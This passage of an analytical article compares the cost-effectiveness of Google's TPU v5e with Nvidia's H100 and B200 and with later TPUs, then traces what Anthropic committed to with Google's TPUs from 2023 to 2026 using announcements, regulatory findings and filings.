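A low price is more likely to last if the chip is also cheap for Google to own, and Patel and Kostovic argued in September 2023 that it was. Google designs its own chips and buys them through Broadcom, which charges a much lower margin than Nvidia does. The purchase price is therefore a smaller part of the total cost of ownership (TCO), which Patel and Kostovic count over four years or more, and power, networking and the rest of the system are a larger part.

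Patel and Kostovic argue that the v5e's design follows from this. Someone who has paid Nvidia's price for a chip wants as much work from it as possible, so it makes sense for an H100 to draw several times the power of a v5e to run faster. Google gains less from running a cheap chip that hard, and does better with a small one that needs little power and few optical cables. They conclude that the v5e has a large cost advantage for training and serving models with fewer than 200 billion parameters. They also thought that OpenAI would save money by running some of its models on v5e chips instead of A100s and H100s at Microsoft.

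The limit of 200 billion parameters is consistent with the memory in a pod. The training state of a model that size takes 2.4 TB of the pod's 4.1 TB, while a much larger model would need several pods.

The claim about power is harder to accept. Schneider and colleagues measured an average draw of 146 W per v5e, including its share of the host. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about 1.5 cents an hour, or $510 over four years. This is small next to a rental price of $0.54 an hour. It could matter to Google if the chip itself costs only one or two thousand dollars, but Google hasn't published its costs. The v5e also used more energy than the v4 for the same amount of arithmetic, despite being a small chip.

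A bigger problem is the lack of independent benchmarks. Patel and Kostovic's data came from Google and an unnamed startup that used the chip, and only paying subscribers can see the resulting costs for GPT-3 and Llama 65B. The MLPerf results include a verified speed for the v5e but not its cost to Google. Even if the argument is right and Google could afford to rent the chip out cheaply, it may not always choose to.

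### The v5e against Nvidia's H100

The DeepMind textbook recommends the v5e for serving because it has the most arithmetic per dollar. With prices from February 2025, *Serving LLaMA 3-70B on TPUs* gives 5.8 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar for the v5e, 3.9 × 10¹⁷ for the v5p and 3.3 × 10¹⁷ for the H100. The result depends heavily on the H100's price, which was $10.80 an hour at Google. The H100 has about five times the v5e's peak bf16 speed, so the two chips would offer equal arithmetic per dollar if the H100 cost about $6 an hour. The H100 has only about four times the v5e's memory bandwidth, which makes the v5e somewhat more competitive when generating text.

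The table shows the H100 price at which the two chips tie. Below it, the H100 is the better deal.

| v5e price per hour | Tie on peak arithmetic | Tie on memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| $1.20 (on demand) | $6.00 | $4.80 |
| $0.84 (one year, or calendar mode) | $4.20 | $3.40 |
| $0.60 (flex-start) | $3.00 | $2.40 |
| $0.54 (three years) | $2.70 | $2.20 |

In September 2026, Google Cloud charged $4.79 an hour for an H100 on flex-start and $5.20 in calendar mode. With both chips on flex-start, the v5e provided about 60% more arithmetic and about twice the memory bandwidth per dollar. Its advantage was somewhat smaller with both in calendar mode.

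Other companies charge far less for an H100. The rental company GMI Cloud puts the cost of serving a 70-billion-parameter model on one H100 at $0.69 per million tokens at 800 tokens per second, which implies a price of about $2 an hour. At that price, the H100 is better value than the v5e on both measures, even with a three-year commitment to the v5e. One vendor's example is weak evidence for a market price, but the H100 would have to cost more than $2.70 an hour before the v5e offered more arithmetic per dollar.

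The H100 also costs less per token at measured speeds. SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B · Performance per Dollar* gives $0.22 per million tokens for an H100 that serves each user 53 tokens per second, with prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each. That assumes $1.17 an hour, the estimated cost to a large cloud company that owns the chip. At Google's flex-start price, the H100's cost rises to $0.90 per million tokens, or $1.80 if only the generated tokens count. The v5e, at 42 tokens per second, costs $3.97 per million tokens on flex-start, and each user got only 21 tokens per second.

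This comparison is unfair to the v5e because it sets software from 2023 against software from 2026. A v5e would need to generate about 93 tokens per second to tie with an H100 at Google's price, which should be possible for such short conversations, and about 220 to tie with an H100 at $2. For a buyer who can leave Google Cloud, it is reasonable to assume that the H100 is cheaper until a test of their own model shows otherwise.

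### Trillium and Ironwood

Google's later TPUs have also weakened the case for the v5e. Google Cloud advertises that Trillium delivers up to 2.1 times the v5e's performance per dollar when training large language models such as Llama 3.1 405B. That figure is the ratio of the two chips' peak speeds per dollar, so it holds only if Trillium reaches about the same share of its peak as the v5e does. This may take sustained tuning. Sail Research's *Chasing Speed of Light on TPU v6e* describes how the company raised Trillium's utilization from 32% to 63% when serving Gemma 4 31B, a Google model.

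Trillium's advantage is smaller for serving. Google claims it has up to 3 times the v5e's inference throughput, and it costs 2.25 times as much, so it delivers up to a third more throughput per dollar. But the v5e has 12% more memory bandwidth per dollar, so it may be the cheaper chip for long conversations, where reading the cache takes most of the time.

Ironwood is a much larger chip than the v5e, and its list price is ten times as high. *Negotiating Google Cloud When GPU and TPU Capacity Is the Scarce Good*, a buyers' guide from the consultancy Redress Compliance, lists Ironwood at $12.00 an hour on demand and $5.40 with a three-year commitment. Ironwood's peak 8-bit speed is 11.7 times the v5e's, so at list price it provides only 17% more speed per dollar.

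*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) presented the first third-party inference results for Ironwood in September 2026. An earlier outside test, Ronan's *TPU vs GPU*, had compared Trillium with Nvidia's H100 and H200. Ibarra's team at SemiAnalysis served Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters, and found that Ironwood produced up to 50% more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's B200. When the advantage was 50%, each user received 20 tokens per second and Ironwood's throughput was only 5% higher. Almost all of the advantage came from a lower hourly cost, as it had with the v5e and the v4.

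That hourly cost is SemiAnalysis's estimate of what it costs to own the chips. Renters pay several times as much, but Ironwood still gives them about 40% more tokens per dollar at the same speed per user on flex-start, where it costs $6.00 an hour and a B200 costs about $8.06.

The result has limits. Google engineers helped tune the software for this one model. Users also waited longer for the first token on Ironwood, 5.4 seconds on average against 3.8 on the B200. Nvidia's GPUs still led when they used 4-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood lacks. Nvidia's rack-sized GB300 system also produced about 30% more tokens per dollar at medium response times when it ran prompt processing and generation on separate chips. Google hadn't yet optimized that method for outside users.

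Ibarra and colleagues' results support Patel and Kostovic's claim that Google's cheap supply of chips can make up for lower speed. But they don't support the claim that a small chip is the best way to use that supply, since Ironwood has two large dies and nearly twelve times the v5e's peak speed.

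## What Anthropic undertook to do with the TPU v5e

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, is the most prominent customer Google has named for the v5e. In November 2023 Google announced that Anthropic was using the chip to serve Claude. The announcement included no order for chips, and Anthropic's much larger TPU agreements of 2025 and 2026 are for later generations.

### Before the announcement

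Anthropic chose Google Cloud as its cloud provider in February 2023, half a year before Google introduced the v5e. It planned to use Google's "GPU and TPU clusters to train, scale, and deploy its AI systems" but did not name a TPU generation. Around the same time, Google was paying $300 million for a stake of roughly 10% in Anthropic, according to Mollman (2023), citing the Financial Times. The two companies had already signed a first letter on Google's special rights in October 2022, according to the British competition authority's decision *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (CMA, 2024).

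When Google launched the v5e in preview that August, Vahdat and Lohmeyer included an endorsement from Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders. Brown expected that Google's new infrastructure, which included both the v5e and the Nvidia-based A3, "will bring price-performance benefits for our workloads". Two speech-technology companies, AssemblyAI and Gridspace, reported measured speedups or savings in the same post, but Brown made a prediction and gave no measurements. He also said that Anthropic already ran GPUs and TPUs at scale on Google Kubernetes Engine. Most of those TPUs were presumably older chips, since the v5e had only just entered preview.

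In September Amazon, which also designs AI chips, agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic and became its "primary cloud provider". A month later an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that Google would invest up to $2 billion, with $500 million upfront and the rest over time (Hu, *Google agrees to invest up to $2 billion in OpenAI rival Anthropic*, Reuters, 2023). This was on top of $550 million from earlier in the year, according to Bloomberg's *Google to Invest $2 Billion in AI Startup Anthropic, WSJ Says* (2023).

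Before that investment, Anthropic had signed a multi-year contract with Google Cloud. Music Business Worldwide, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the contract was worth more than $3 billion. If the figures are right, Anthropic had agreed to spend more on Google's cloud than the $2.55 billion that Google had invested or promised that year.

We can infer almost nothing about the v5e from the contract's value, because Anthropic could have spent most of the money on Nvidia GPUs. The full $3 billion would rent about 210,000 v5e chips for three years at $0.54 an hour, the three-year list price in 2026. That is four times as many chips as Google used in its record training run.

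### The wording of 8 November 2023

Google Cloud (2023) issued the announcement, which quotes both companies' chief executives, neither of whom mentions the v5e. Much of the announcement is about AI safety bodies and Google's security products.

The sentences about the chip are not quite consistent. In the opening, Anthropic "will leverage" the v5e for inference, but in a later passage it is "now one of the first companies to deploy at scale TPU v5e". Most likely, Anthropic had started using the chip and planned to use more. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, contributed a quotation, so Anthropic presumably approved the text. It is therefore safe to conclude that Anthropic was serving Claude on v5e chips by late 2023, or was about to.

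Google did not say how many TPU v5e chips Anthropic used, at what price or for how long. "At scale" could mean a few hundred chips or tens of thousands. Google did say that Anthropic had one of the industry's largest Google Kubernetes Engine clusters, but that software manages GPUs as well as TPUs, so the cluster's size doesn't show how many TPUs Anthropic used.

On training, Google wrote that with Multislice Anthropic "can scale its LLMs" past the limits of one pod, to tens of thousands of chips. This sentence, the easiest to misread, describes what the product allows. Vahdat and Lohmeyer had used very similar words in August about customers in general. Anthropic wouldn't have needed Multislice for the use Google announced, because a single v5e pod can hold the int8 weights of a model with up to 4 trillion parameters.

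Anthropic may have trained models on the v5e, but the announcement isn't evidence that it did. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) reports that Anthropic trained Sonnet and Opus 4.5 on several types of hardware, including TPUs. Those models came two years after the announcement, and *TPUv7* doesn't specify which TPUs Anthropic used.

Google said the reason for the choice was performance per dollar. It supported this with its own comparisons with the v4 and published no measurements from Anthropic.

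### What Anthropic actually promised, and to whom

Anthropic made a binding promise to Google to spend money on computing. In 2024, the CMA examined whether their partnership counted as a merger, and Google told it that Anthropic had made a "compute commitment". The CMA redacted the amount and period from its published decision, along with the share of Anthropic's computing that came from Google in 2023. The published text does not link the commitment to the v5e, and the capacity Google supplied included Nvidia chips.

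The CMA's decision also includes Google's statement that Anthropic used the v5e to serve Claude. The CMA cites Google's own blog post as the source, so the decision doesn't independently confirm the claim.

Google was an investor in Anthropic as well as its supplier, so Anthropic's choice of the TPU v5e is weaker evidence that the chip is good value than a demanding customer's choice would usually be. Google stood to gain from Anthropic's cloud spending and from any rise in the value of its stake, so it could afford to offer terms that an ordinary customer wouldn't get. Bloomberg described such investments as a way to nudge AI companies towards the investor's own cloud tools.

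There are good reasons to give the choice some weight. Google's shares in Anthropic carried no votes, it had no seat on the board, and the supply arrangement was not exclusive. The CMA concluded that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. When the investigation began, Google told ABC News that Anthropic "is free to use multiple cloud providers and does" (*Google's partnership with AI startup Anthropic faces scrutiny from UK competition watchdog*). Amazon had also invested in Anthropic and had its own chips to sell, so Anthropic had a reason to favour each supplier and could use each one's offer to bargain with the other.

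However, the CMA was examining whether Google controlled Anthropic, and an independent company can still take a discount from an investor. The announcement suggests that the v5e was good enough to serve a leading commercial model in 2023, but it doesn't show that the chip was the cheapest way to do so at the prices other customers pay.

### Claude on TPUs in 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), published on 17 September, was the next detailed public account of Claude on TPUs. It describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September. According to the postmortem, Anthropic serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs, and one of the bugs involved the compiler that translates models into instructions for TPUs.

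The postmortem shows that Anthropic was still serving Claude on Google's TPUs almost two years after the announcement, but it doesn't specify which generation. Google's newest generally available TPU at the time was Trillium, so the chips may have been v5e, v5p, Trillium or a mixture.

The incident also reminds prospective users that hourly prices leave out some of the cost of switching. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that outside engineers remarked on how hard it is to run one service on three kinds of hardware. Anthropic has specialists for this work. A small company that added v5e chips to its existing GPUs would also have to test a second compiler and trace a second set of faults.

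### The agreements of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's later TPU agreements are far larger, and they are not orders for the v5e.

| Date | Amount | TPU generation |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | "at scale", no number | v5e |
| October 2025 | up to 1 million chips, over 1 GW in 2026 | Ironwood |
| April 2026 | about 3.5 GW from 2027 | "next-generation", unnamed |

Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* (2025) puts the October agreement at tens of billions of dollars. The company didn't specify which generation the million chips were, although Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, mentioned Ironwood in the same announcement. Patel and colleagues say all of them are Ironwood. In their account, Anthropic buys 400,000 from Broadcom in finished racks for about $10 billion and rents the other 600,000 from Google Cloud for an estimated $42 billion.

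The electricity figures support the same conclusion. At the measured average of 146 W per chip, a million v5es would use about 0.15 GW. Even if cooling and peak loads tripled that, the total would be less than half the gigawatt Anthropic announced.

The estimated rent also suggests that list prices are a poor guide to what a customer of this size pays. The $42 billion for 600,000 chips is $70,000 per chip, which would rent an Ironwood for about 18 months at the three-year list price of $5.40 an hour. Over a five-year contract, the same sum would be $1.60 an hour. Patel and colleagues don't state the contract's length, but Anthropic probably pays much less than the list price, and may have done so for the v5e too.

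In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts of next-generation TPU capacity" from 2027. CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* quotes a securities filing in which Broadcom put its part at about 3.5 gigawatts. The agreement came six days after Ironwood became generally available, so "next-generation" presumably means Ironwood's successor. The new capacity is on top of the gigawatt for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and Anthropic's use of it depends on the company's continued commercial success.

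The latest figures come from Anthropic's stock market listing documents and mostly combine TPUs with other chips. A filing of 2 November 2026 lists $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of this is subject to cancellation rights or to conditions that the parties haven't yet met. The total doesn't measure TPU orders, because the hardware in the filing includes Nvidia and AMD GPUs and Trainium as well as Google TPUs.

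Anthropic's compute costs were 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). Revenue was $17.0 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), so compute costs for the quarter were about $9.9 billion. That is more than three times the reported minimum value of the whole multi-year contract from 2023.

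Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion and estimates that less than a third of it went to serving Claude's users, the job for which Google announced the v5e.

The overlap between supplier and investor has also grown. Google has an option to buy $10 billion of non-voting Anthropic shares at the listing price. Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease TPUs, and Anthropic warns in its filing that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*). The loan carries 9% interest, which is added to the debt (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Anthropic's repeated and growing orders are better evidence that TPUs suit it than the 2023 announcement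 was. But the orders are for chips with many times the v5e's speed and memory, and a buyer who needs neither a loan from the chip's supplier nor a million chips will face different prices.
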